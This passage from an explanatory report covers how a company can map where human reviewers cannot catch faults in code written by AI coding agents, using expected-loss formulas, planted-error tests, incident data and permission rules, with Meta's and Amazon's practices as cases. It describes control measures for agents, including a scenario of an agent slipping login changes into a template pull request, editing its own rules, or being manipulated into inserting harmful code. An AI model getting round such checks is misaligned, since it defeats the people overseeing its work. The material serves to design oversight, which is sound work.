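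The report templates are also the only blind spot of the five. Nobody reviews them, but an employee who took the test found 70% of the planted errors, so somebody could check them. There's little reason to hurry, since reviewing every template change would only cut the loss from $5,000 to $1,500.

If the company had ranked its units by the number of unreviewed changes, it would have put migrations last:

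| Unit | Unreviewed changes | Serious faults that reach users | Expected yearly loss ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report templates | 500 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Search | 480 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Login | 40 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Billing | 20 | 0.9 | 46 |
| Database migrations | 0 | 0.6 | 128 |

### What the formula leaves out

Chemical engineers have used a similar calculation, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), for about 30 years. As the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) outlines it, LOPA combines how often something goes wrong with the probability that each safeguard fails. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), two of the method's originators describe how people misuse it. Their most important rule is that the safeguards must be independent, so an analyst may not count the same work group, such as one shift of operators, twice in the same scenario.

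The loss formula partly avoids this problem because the company measures m only on faults that people missed. *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021) recommends the same approach for chemical plants, where probabilities that depend on what has already failed give more accurate results. But a company can still count a check twice. If Ana uses an AI reviewer when she reviews code, the faults it finds already raise her detection rate. The company should then count that AI reviewer in m only for faults that Ana missed while using it and that it finds afterward. If two people review each change, d should be the detection rate of the pair.

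A check can also work less often in practice than in a trial. Bridges and colleagues give the example of pressure relief valves. Several companies found that the valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. But staff had accidentally left a nearby shut-off valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag meant to keep it open, and this stops the relief valve from working. Similarly, if a set of tests catches 90% of faults but engineers skip it for one change in five, it catches only 72% of faults in practice.

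The 2% fault rate for every unit is a simplification. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, trained models to predict which code changes at Amazon's Prime Video would cause an incident. A model given only the complexity of the code had an F1 score of 0.81, while one given only the size of the change scored 0.57. A company whose login code is much more complicated than its templates should therefore expect a higher fault rate in login.

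Incident records are the obvious source for f, but they include only the faults that got past every check. About 5% of Prime Video's commits to production led to an incident, according to Kurup and colleagues, so the share that contained a serious fault before review and testing was presumably higher. To estimate f, the company has to divide its incident rate by the share of faults that get through its checks. Suppose it has had four serious incidents from 800 billing changes, a rate of 0.5%. Only 23% of billing faults get past both people and tests, so the estimate is

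0.005 ÷ (0.46 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2%

Entering 0.5% as f would give the reviewers and tests credit twice and make the loss look about four times too small.

Old records of human-written code can be misleading here, because AI-written code can look better or worse than human-written code depending on the record. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-written changes typically caused about 1.3 times as many build failures as human ones, but developers had to undo them less often after release.

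Follow-up fixes are another possible measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also opened more pull requests for new features, which faulty code shouldn't cause, so they were apparently just busier. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference fell to 0.3 points and could easily have been chance.

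Costs are the hardest input to estimate. The average of $200,000 for a faulty migration could mean that every fault costs about that much, or that nine faults in ten cost $10,000 and the tenth costs $1.91 million because it destroys customers' data. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but only the second might bankrupt a small company, so the map should also have a column for the worst plausible loss.

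### How much the ranking depends on the numbers

If f is the same in every unit, an error in f multiplies every expected loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. With f at 4%, the expected loss would be $256,000 from migrations and $120,000 from login.

The zero for migrations is a bigger worry because it comes from only ten planted errors. The true detection rate could be as high as 26%, in which case the loss would be

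40 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.26) × (1 − 0.2) × 200 ≈ 95

Migrations would still rank first, ahead of login at 60. They would lose first place only if the reviewers found more than 53% of faults, or if the average fault cost less than about $94,000 instead of $200,000.

Several inputs can be wrong at once, though. Suppose login's automated catch rate of 50% comes from a trial in which tests caught five errors out of ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so login's expected loss could be from $23,000 to $97,000. If login's tests are as weak as that interval allows and the migration reviewers are as good as their own interval allows, the two units have nearly the same expected loss.

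The company can therefore be fairly sure that migrations and login are both worse than search and templates, but less sure whether migrations or login is worse. Bridges and colleagues expect their method to be right only to the nearest power of ten, even when analysts follow all its rules. By that standard, the difference between 128 and 5 is meaningful, but 60 and 46 are too close to rank. Testing login with more errors would help settle the order of the top two, while a better estimate for search would not change the ranking.

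With more units, it's easier to let a computer pick a random value from each input's range, calculate all the losses, and repeat this several thousand times. A unit that ranks in the top three in 95% of the runs belongs there. One whose rank moves between second and fifteenth needs more testing before anyone relies on its position.

### Connections within and between units

Varying each input separately can also miss the fact that the inputs may be related. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, criticized a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which targets to defend. They pointed out that the formula omits correlations among these factors, which can reverse its rankings.

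The same thing can happen in billing. Suppose 20 of its 200 changes affect payouts, where a fault costs $410,000, and a fault in any of the other 180 costs $10,000. The average is still $50,000. Reviewers don't look at 20 of the changes each year, and if none of those affect payouts, the expected loss is about $41,000. But engineers may make payout changes in a hurry at night and merge them without review. If the 20 unreviewed changes are the 20 payout changes, the expected loss is about $89,000, which is more than login's, even though every average in the table stays the same.

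The remedy is to split the unit and give payouts their own row, because the cost of a fault and the chance of a review differ sharply from the rest of billing. Splitting every unit this way would leave too few changes and test results in each row, so splitting makes sense only where the cost of a fault varies a lot within the unit.

An error in one unit can also show up in another. If a migration stores prices in the wrong currency, customers will notice the error in their bills. The company should count the cost once, under migrations, where the fault began. If the incident log lists the error as a billing failure, billing will look riskier than it is and migrations will look safer.

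Two units can also depend on the same person. Suppose Ana is the only employee who can find errors in billing and login. If she leaves, the detection rate falls to zero in both, their combined loss rises from $106,000 to $180,000, and the company has three blind spots instead of one.

CodeScene's *Mitigate the Bus Factor via the Off-Boarding Simulation* describes how to use authorship data to simulate such departures. A company could do the same with test results by setting one person's detection rate to zero across the whole map.

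### When categories work better

Most companies won't have all these measurements at first, and multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, argues in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* that numbers are more useful when the data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure them. It judges that vulnerability management meets neither condition and recommends categories instead. It also warns about cut-offs, because a common severity score is accurate only to within half a point, so a vulnerability that scores 8.9 could easily belong above the 9.0 line for "critical".

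Wheeler makes a similar case for comprehension, preferring a "coarse but honest" measure to a precise one of the wrong thing. But categories can also be very misleading. Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

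The invented company is close to that case, since its cheapest faults are its most common. Suppose it gives each unit one to three points for frequency and one to three for cost, then multiplies them:

| Points | Serious faults reaching users per year | Cost of one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | $10,000 to $99,999 |
| 3 | Over 4 | $100,000 or more |

Migrations get 1 × 3 = 3 points, and report templates get 3 × 1 = 3. The matrix therefore ranks them equally, although the expected loss from migrations is about 25 times as large. Billing gets 2 points and ranks below the templates.

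Carmakers had similar trouble with failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers rated each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplied the ratings. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives two failures that both score 120. One threatens people's lives but is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2), and the other has a barely noticeable effect but is very hard to detect (2 × 6 × 10). In 2019, American and German industry groups published a handbook that replaces the multiplied score with a table of high, medium and low priorities. The table gives severity the most weight, so the dangerous failure is a high priority and the trivial one is a low priority.

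The loss formula is less prone to this mistake because it uses dollar amounts, which can differ by a factor of 200, while ratings from 1 to 10 can differ only tenfold. But the formula needs a cost for each fault, and rules work better when it's hard to set a believable price, as with an injury or a leak of medical records. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes fixed rules that assign each coding task to one of three levels of human oversight based on four kinds of risk. The rules are meant to fail safely when information about a task is uncertain.

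A company starting its first map could ask only two questions about each unit. Could a serious error do damage that the company would not tolerate? Has any available person shown that they can find such an error? A unit goes in the top category if the first answer is yes and the second is no, and "don't know" counts as the worse answer until somebody tests the unit. This method puts migrations at the top without any arithmetic. It doesn't rank units within a category, so the formula becomes useful once a category has too many units to deal with at once.

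The map should show blind spots separately even after the company starts using the formula. If agents made only ten migrations a year instead of 40, the expected loss would fall to $32,000, below billing and login, but nobody would be any better at checking the migrations. A manager who saw only the expected losses might decide that agents could safely make more migrations.

### Comparing the map with later incidents

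The company can test its map by saving a dated copy and comparing it with what happens next. The copy matters because people tend to adjust their estimates after an incident, which makes the map seem to have predicted it. Incidents that the company used to estimate f don't count as a test.

Someone then has to trace each incident to the change that caused it. Prime Video requires engineers to write a report after each incident, documenting the cause and linking to the responsible commits. Kurup and colleagues used an AI model to extract these links from 377 reports of incidents caused by changes, and experts checked the links by hand. The researchers kept only the 149 risky commits they could link with confidence. Even with mandatory reports, this took a lot of work because teams wrote them in different formats.

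Incident reports often omit which check should have caught a defect earlier, the information a map of blind spots most needs. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of one person running a system of coding agents, examined 18 incidents, and the records for ten of them didn't show this. Without that information, the company can learn that billing had three incidents but not whether it had overestimated its reviewers or its tests. Incident reports should therefore also record whether a person reviewed the change and which checks ran on it but missed the fault.

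A company with few incidents has to be patient. The formula predicts 0.64 serious faults a year from migrations. If they occur at random, the chance of a year with none is

e^(−0.64) ≈ 53%

The worst unit on the map will thus have a clean record in more than half of all years, and in about 90% of 60-day periods. The templates will have about five faults a year, so a simple count of incidents would make the map look wrong even if every number in it were right.

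The company can get more from its data by combining similar units and comparing changes per incident. *EngThrive* (2026), a framework for measuring engineering work, uses pull requests per incident as a main measure of quality. It warns that a low ratio can mean either too many incidents or too few pull requests. For the invented company, the formula predicts one incident for every 63 migrations and one for every 217 billing changes. This comparison leaves out cost and the number of changes, so it tests how well the map describes the checks themselves.

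Near misses, in which a check stops a serious fault before it does damage, are more common than incidents in most units. Bridges and colleagues believe that chemical plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for each loss, but the actual ratio is about two. In software, review comments and failed tests can supply many of these reports. But a blind spot has few near misses, because nobody notices the faults. Billing should have about 3.3 near misses for each serious fault that reaches users, while migrations should have only one for every four such faults. A unit with hardly any near misses may be very safe, or its reviewers may be missing the faults.

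Wheeler also expects slower repairs and more failed first fixes where people don't understand the code. The company can check this by comparing incidents of similar difficulty in units where someone passed the tests and units where nobody did, counting repairs made by agents separately. If the first fix failed in 6 of 10 incidents in units where nobody passed and in 4 of 20 elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the tests measured something useful.

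### Published tests of risk predictions

Researchers have tested many ways to predict where software will fail. Meta built a model that estimates how likely each code change is to cause a severe incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested it on past changes and compared it with choosing changes at random:

| Changes held back | Severe incidents caught at random | Severe incidents caught with the model |
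|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% |

A company can judge its own map the same way, by calculating what share of its incident losses came from the units ranked highest. It should also compare the map with a simple alternative, such as ranking units by last year's incidents. If the alternative does as well, the company has little reason to pay for planted-error tests.

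The simple alternative can score well overall and still miss first failures. Brown and Cox quote a warning about a system for predicting political crises. Models that mostly repeated the past scored well, because countries in conflict usually stay in conflict, but they missed every new outbreak. The equivalent in a company would be a module that has never failed and nobody understands. So the company should look separately at units that had their first serious incident after it made the map.

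The effort of checking each unit matters too. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) discusses effort-aware metrics, which measure how well a ranking puts the faulty parts first, and proposes ranking by predicted defect density. Migrations stand out even more by a similar measure, expected loss per change, which is $3,200 for migrations, $750 for login and $10 for report templates.

Some evidence suggests that information about people improves predictions. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure On Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) measured how complicated the organization behind each part of Windows Vista was. They found that these measures identified failure-prone parts significantly better than the code's complexity, its test coverage or how often it had changed. But people wrote that code, and the researchers didn't test what anyone understood.

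Meta has also tested its risk scores by using them to help decide which code changes can go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. An AI-written change can skip human review only if it has a low risk score and passes both fixed rules and an AI review. RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes. They caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers had to undo them a third as often.

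These results suggest that Meta can identify safe changes, but they don't show that human review was unnecessary, since RADAR selects changes that would have caused few incidents anyway. Meta also loosened the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety didn't suffer, but they give only combined rates, so readers can't compare incident rates before and after. They acknowledge that other conditions may have changed too, and that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several go live together.

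An accurate prediction is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Retrospective* (2025), a look back at research on defect prediction, describes a telecommunications company whose models predicted 87% of code defects. The company cut its inspection effort by 72% and had 44% fewer defects after release. But Lewis, Lin and colleagues introduced a bug prediction algorithm across Google and found no identifiable change in how developers behaved (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013).

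Acting on a map also makes its accuracy harder to judge. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) reports that outages fell substantially in files that engineers had reworked. If the invented company trains someone to check migrations and then has no incidents there, the map will seem to have exaggerated the danger. Part of the improvement may also be luck, because a unit picked after an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year anyway. The company should therefore record when it intervened in each unit, and compare the old map only with incidents from before that date.

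These studies all predicted where faults or incidents would occur, but none tested whether incidents are more common or more costly where reviewers fail planted-error tests, which is the main assumption behind a map of blind spots. Models of lost knowledge are similarly untested. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) uses made-up parameters and leaves calibration with real data to future work. A company that uses the loss formula is therefore partly running an experiment and has good reason to keep careful records.

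### Testing the units that look safe

Further testing of only the units ranked highest on the map can correct false alarms, but it can't find problems in units ranked too low. In Meta's historical test, 15.4% of severe incidents came from the half of changes that the model rated safer.

Each round of tests should therefore include a few units picked at random from the bottom of the map, and any unit whose good rating depends on an old result. Suppose billing's 60% detection rate was measured before two experienced engineers left, and a new test gives 20%. Billing's expected loss would rise from $46,000 to $82,000, and it would move from third place to second even though it had no incidents.

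A lack of incidents is especially weak evidence where errors are hard to notice. If the search engine leaves out one product in fifty, customers will buy something else and nobody will complain. For a few such units, the company could pay an outside expert to examine a random sample of last year's changes. If the expert finds three serious faults in 60 search changes that passed every check, about 5% of the changes have a hidden fault, whereas the formula predicted less than 0.4%.

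## Using the map to assign human oversight

The invented company's map ranks database migrations first, with an expected yearly loss of $128,000, and login second, with $60,000. More reviews would help login but not migrations, where people already review every change and find none of the faults. The company therefore needs to know why errors get through in a unit before it sends anyone to work on it.

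### When nobody has looked

If someone could find the errors but nobody reviews the changes, the company can require a review of every change or of a random sample. The choice depends mainly on the cost of a fault. A login fault costs $100,000 on average, so every login change deserves a review.

A fault in a report template costs only $1,000, so reviewing a sample is enough. Suppose an employee who finds 70% of faults reviews 20 of the year's 500 template changes. At the current fault rate of 2%, he has a 25% chance of finding at least one fault, and his reviews prevent only about $140 in losses. But the company can also use his reviews to detect a large rise in the fault rate. If a new version of the agent put serious faults in 20% of its changes, he would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single find could easily be chance, but two or more would justify a closer look, because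 that would happen in only 3% of years at the old rate and 79% at the new one.

Nobody who writes or requests changes should know in advance which ones will be in the sample. The employee can review the sampled changes after the merge, so nobody has to wait for him. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta already allows late review for some changes that people write. An engineer whose change passes a series of automatic checks can release it at once and get a human review later. Late review would suit templates, which the company can easily restore, but not a migration that deletes data.

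### When nobody can judge the work

The most direct remedy for a lack of competence is to train someone. For database migrations, an outside specialist could take an engineer through old migrations with known faults and explain how each fault caused damage. The company should then test her on faults she hasn't seen, because she may remember the others.

Few developers have come across training in code review, but those who have seem to value it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. They asked some of them which measures they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most:

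| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| A limit on the size or complexity of a change | 18% | 11% |
| Review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
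| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

Training is near the bottom in the last column only because so few people had encountered it. Among those who had, about four in five put it in their top two, compared with about one in seven for meetings and messages. These are opinions about what helped, and someone who had seen only two measures had little choice but to put both in their top two. Still, a company shouldn't dismiss training just because few developers name it.

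The company can also change the work instead of the staff. Suppose a migration splits each customer's name into two fields. The company could add the new fields, copy the names across and keep the old field for a month before deleting it, so that the original names are still there if the split goes wrong. If this cut the average cost of a faulty migration from $200,000 to $50,000, the expected loss would fall from $128,000 to $32,000. Migrations would remain a blind spot, because the reviewers would still find nothing.

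Rewriting a unit costs more and makes sense mainly when nobody can explain its design. If an agent rewrites it alone, nobody will understand the new code either. An engineer needs to decide the structure and follow the work so that at least one person understands the result.

The quickest remedy is to stop agents from changing the unit unless a person can judge the change. But somebody still has to write the migrations, and people who can't find a fault in one may not be able to write a safe one. Until the company trains or hires someone who can, it may have to postpone every migration that isn't urgent.

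### When nobody has time

Kerner reports that 45% of respondents to LeadDev's survey of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, the average change that people merged roughly doubled in size within a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines of code per developer. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

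Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this shortage with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the two economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends if neither had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because the adoption date depends partly on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and trials.

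*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the November 2026 version of a paper covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% but completed tasks by only 13.7%, and the evidence for even that increase was borderline. The time between submitting a pull request and getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, reviews took longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change.

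Two days before his summary, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the large increase in code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew that claim because reviews at these firms had become slower and more thorough, and the number of bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly. He concludes that reviewers are catching the extra errors. That may be right, but he points out that firms that pay for such software are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. The number of bug reports would also stay steady if nobody had noticed the new errors yet.

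Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck. AI raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%, a gap they attribute to the human work that remains between coding and release.

Hiring is a slow way to add reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, so a new employee can't take over much of the review queue until they have learned the code. AI reviewers haven't solved the problem either. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, although 68% of respondents thought it had made them faster. The most likely explanation is that people turn to AI when their queues are already long.

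The company can also limit the amount of work coming in. If reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and agents submit 25, the queue grows by five a week and reaches 260 after a year. With a limit on open pull requests, an agent can't submit another until somebody has dealt with an earlier one. People then have to decide which requests matter, and some requests won't. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that agents often add code for needs that may never arise, and that the author often turns out not to have wanted it.

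Smaller changes also make review easier. Nearly half of the developers surveyed said the changes they had recently had to review were too large at least half the time. Splitting a 2,000-line change into ten parts lets a reviewer keep each 200-line part in mind and send back a faulty one without delaying the other nine. It doesn't save much time by itself, because there are still 2,000 lines to read.

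A company can also give some of the work back to whoever requested the change. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and testing that an author skips and a reviewer then has to do. Having authors check their own changes first, the most popular measure in the table, reduces that debt but doesn't replace an independent review.

### How to spend 100 hours

Suppose the invented company can spare 100 staff hours this year and a review takes one hour. The loss formula gives the average saving from reviewing one more change in a unit:

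f × d × (1 − m) × L

Here f is the fault rate, d the detection rate, m the automated catch rate and L the cost of a fault. For login, the saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500.

| Unit | Unreviewed changes | Saving per extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 40 | $500 |
| Billing | 20 | $300 |
| Report templates | 500 | $7 |
| Search | 480 | $3.20 |
| Database migrations | 0 | – |

If the company could buy only reviews, it would spend 40 hours on login and 20 on billing, which would save $26,000. Spending the other 40 hours on templates would save less than $300. Spending all 100 hours on templates, the unit with the most unreviewed changes, would save only $700.

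Suppose, however, that 60 hours of training would enable an engineer to find half of the faults in migrations. She would take over the 40 reviews a year that her colleagues already do to no effect, so the reviews themselves would need no extra hours. The expected loss from migrations, in thousands of dollars, would be

40 × 0.02 × (1 − 1 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) × 200 = 64

This saves $64,000. Reviewing every unreviewed login change takes the remaining 40 hours and lowers login's expected loss from $60,000 to $40,000. The company's total expected loss falls from about $243,000 to $159,000.

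Nobody can know in advance that the training will work so well, but it is the best use of those 60 hours even if the engineer learns to find just 5% of the faults in migrations. That would save more than the best alternative, reviewing the 20 billing changes and 40 templates, which would save about $6,300.

The benefit of the training should also last longer than a year, while the login reviews have to start again every January. In the second year, the company could spend the 60 hours on billing and templates or on training a second migrations reviewer. If the first reviewer leaves, her unit's expected loss goes back to $128,000, so training a second is the better choice if there is more than about a one in ten chance that the first will be gone for the whole year.

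### Tying an agent's permissions to the map

Reviewers' hours are only half of the allocation, because the company also has to decide what agents may do in each unit. It could use rules like these:

| Entry on the map | What an agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The worst plausible loss is tolerable, and the automated checks did well in a trial | Merge its own changes | Review a random sample |
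| A serious loss is possible, and at least two available people have passed a recent test | Propose changes | One of the two approves each change |
| A serious loss is possible, and only one available person has passed | Propose a limited number of changes | That person approves each change, and the company trains a second |
| A serious loss is possible, and nobody available has passed | Write drafts that can't reach users | An outside expert judges any change that can't wait |
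| Nobody has tested the unit, or the result is out of date | The same as in a unit where nobody has passed | Test the unit |

Templates would start in the first row, and migrations would stay in the fourth until the engineer passes her test. The rules depend on the worst plausible loss rather than the expected loss, which can be low simply because agents rarely change a unit.

The system that merges code has to enforce the rules. When an agent submits a pull request, the system looks up the unit of every changed file and applies the strictest rule. Otherwise an agent could change the login code in a pull request that is mostly about templates. The system also needs the names of the people whose approval counts in each unit, and has to cancel the agent's permission when too few of them remain. Agents must not be able to edit the rules or the assignment of files to units.

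In some emergencies, the right reviewer will be asleep. The organization could let a named manager override a rule in these cases if the system records the reason and someone qualified reviews the change the next day. A unit that uses an override every month probably needs another reviewer.

### Practice at Meta, Amazon and the AI companies

Meta's automated review system, RADAR, already gives different permissions to different sources of change. Adams and colleagues describe these rules:

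- **Programs that make a fixed mechanical edit in many files.** Engineers approve the program once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without an AI review of each.
- **Programs that use AI to write the edit.** Every change has to pass RADAR's fixed rules, risk score and AI review.
- **Runbooks, which are preset instructions for an agent to do one kind of job, such as removing unused code.** A runbook also needs a good record over the past 60 days, with no incidents, few changes that people rejected or undid, and a minimum number of merged changes.

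Approved runbooks with a strong record can merge changes that the risk score places among the safest 50%, while others are limited to the safest 20%. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or affect sensitive areas. Approved changes by agents go live after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

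A clean record is weak evidence unless it covers many changes. The invented company's migrations would have no serious faults reach users in about 90% of 60-day periods, even though its reviewers catch no faults in them. This is presumably why Meta asks for a minimum number of changes. To be 95% confident that a runbook causes fewer than one incident per 1,000 changes, a company needs about 3,000 consecutive changes without an incident. Meta's rules concern the change and where it came from, and a map adds whether anyone on the staff could recognize a mistake.

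Amazon reportedly chose a simpler rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described an internal email, first reported by the Financial Times, in which a senior vice president planned further safeguards after a run of problems with the company's site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a briefing note had linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents". PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon played down two outages from the previous December, calling them "extremely limited".

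A rule based on seniority is quick to introduce because seniority is easy to look up. But a senior engineer who has never worked on migrations may approve a faulty one as readily as a junior would. The rule also adds reviews for the people who have the least time, and PC Gamer notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. A company with a map could send each change to someone who has passed a test on that unit, whatever their rank.

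Other organizations have a single rule for all code. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a software security organization, that require human review of every pull request. OpenAI made human review optional for the product that its agent wrote entirely. Anthropic seems to rely mostly on automatic reviews, judging by what the creator of Claude Code has said about the company's stage of adoption. A single rule is easy to follow, but it means that people review a report template as closely as a migration, or review neither.

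### Approving faster to improve the score

Once managers use the map to judge teams, people will find ways to improve their numbers. Suppose the login team has to reach 100% coverage without any extra hours. Its reviewers must now get through 80 changes in the time they used to spend on 40. If this halves their detection rate, they will find no more faults than before:

1 × 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5

But if the company keeps using the old detection rate, the map will show login's expected loss falling from $60,000 to $40,000.

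Many reviewers already feel this kind of pressure. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% said pressure to review faster had become more frequent with AI-assisted coding, and 13% said it had become less frequent. One interviewee said of his colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week.

In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) tells Amazon's engineers that counts of code changes and reviews are deeply flawed measures and can do harm as targets. But he says they have tracked the results that matter quite well, and he expects them to keep doing so for some time. They may become less reliable in teams that start working towards the numbers. Woodruff points out that a company can shorten its approval times by making changes easier to understand or by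 letting more of them through automatically, and a dashboard will show the same improvement either way.

The company should therefore never set a target for coverage or speed alone. It should credit a team with a lower expected loss only after a new planted-error test that gives reviewers the same time per change as they normally have. Somebody outside the team should choose the errors to plant and estimate the losses from failures, because a team could also improve its score by planting errors that are easy to find or by underestimating those losses.

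### When reviewers stop looking closely

Detection rates can also fall without anyone trying to game the map. Yu and colleagues found that as people gained experience, they approved more of agents' changes and commented less. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the opposite of their finding that projects have become less willing to merge agents' work without a human review. Both findings can be true, since a project can review more changes while each reviewer reads less carefully.

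Fatigue probably contributes. More than half of the respondents to one part of the survey by Newman and colleagues said review was more draining than before, and about as many said they had less patience and focus for it.

One remedy is to keep some planted errors in the normal queue all year. If 100 changes contain two real faults, a reviewer sees one in every 50 changes and may stop expecting any. Adding five faulty changes brings the total to seven in 105, or one in 15. Reviewers should hear the result immediately, so that a miss reminds them to look for faults rather than counting against their record. Letting agents merge safe changes on their own also helps, because people then spend less time approving changes that are almost never wrong.

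Companies can also rotate reviewers, but only among people who have passed the unit's test. A new reviewer who doesn't know the code may find fewer problems, even when paying closer attention.

### When the map goes out of date

Agents can rewrite a unit faster than the company can retest it. If they replace a random 3% of a module's lines each week, the share of the original code that is left after 26 weeks is

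0.97^26 ≈ 45%

A reviewer who passed a test in January would be judging mostly different code by July. She may have kept up by reviewing the changes, but the old test can't show that.

Test results should therefore expire after a set amount of change rather than on a fixed date. The company might retest a unit when agents have replaced a quarter of its lines, which would take about nine or ten weeks in this module. It should also retest when a reviewer leaves or the unit's design changes. When a result expires, the agents' permissions should shrink automatically, because a reminder would be easy to ignore.

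Letting AI work without human review also makes the map outdated, because people lose knowledge they would have gained by reviewing. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing is "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", which made him reluctant to let his review agent work alone. Adams and colleagues think that Meta doesn't lose much shared knowledge through RADAR at present, because the changes it handles differ from those that people normally review. They warn that the loss could grow as RADAR takes on more changes.

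The staff will gradually forget how a unit works if agents merge their own changes to it. That is acceptable for report templates until the sales team starts using them to print invoices. The company should therefore reconsider a unit's worst plausible loss whenever people start using it for something new, as well as when its code changes.

### When testing becomes surveillance

A map that shows who understands what also records what each employee doesn't understand. Companies already have plenty of related data. Jellyfish combines personnel records, coding activity, assigned tasks, calendars and AI tool use. Chen and Stratton had only anonymized and aggregated data, but an employer could combine records like Jellyfish's with individual test results to build a detailed profile of every engineer.

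Engineers who expect that will hide what they don't know. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, sees a similar problem in Terkowitz's memo, which invites engineers to report where AI doesn't help them but also recommends watching the teams that use it least. Neely expects people to keep such findings to themselves if usage figures affect their careers.

Recording only how many people passed in each unit helps protect individuals, but not in a small team. If a unit has one possible reviewer and the map shows that nobody passed, everyone knows who failed. The company therefore needs a rule that managers may not use the results in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. Whoever runs the tests should be outside the engineers' chain of command and delete the individual answers once the unit's entry is on the map. The merging system needs names to find the right reviewer, but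 its list of people who may approve a change needn't include their scores or anyone who failed.

### Who may see the map

The same map would help an attacker, who could be an outsider, an employee or a manipulated agent. Someone who wanted to slip harmful code into the invented company's systems would learn from the map that its reviewers approve faulty migrations every time.

The full map should go only to the few people who assign reviewers and set permissions, and the company should log who opens it. Engineers need the entries for the units they work on, since they can't help fix gaps they don't know about. Agents need no access. When an agent submits a change, the merging system can name the people who have to approve it, without giving the reason. The company should keep the list of changes in the next random sample secret from everyone who might submit a change.

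Parts of the map will leak anyway, because anyone can see which changes go through quickly. Strict permissions limit the damage. If agents can't change migrations and an outside expert judges every urgent one, an attacker gains little from knowing that the staff can't check migrations.

The units where agents merge their own changes are then the easier target for an attacker. An accidental fault in a report template costs $1,000, but a malicious template might send customers' data to a stranger. Before the company lets agents merge template changes, it should estimate the worst loss from a deliberate attack as well as from a mistake, and restrict the templates to the data they need.
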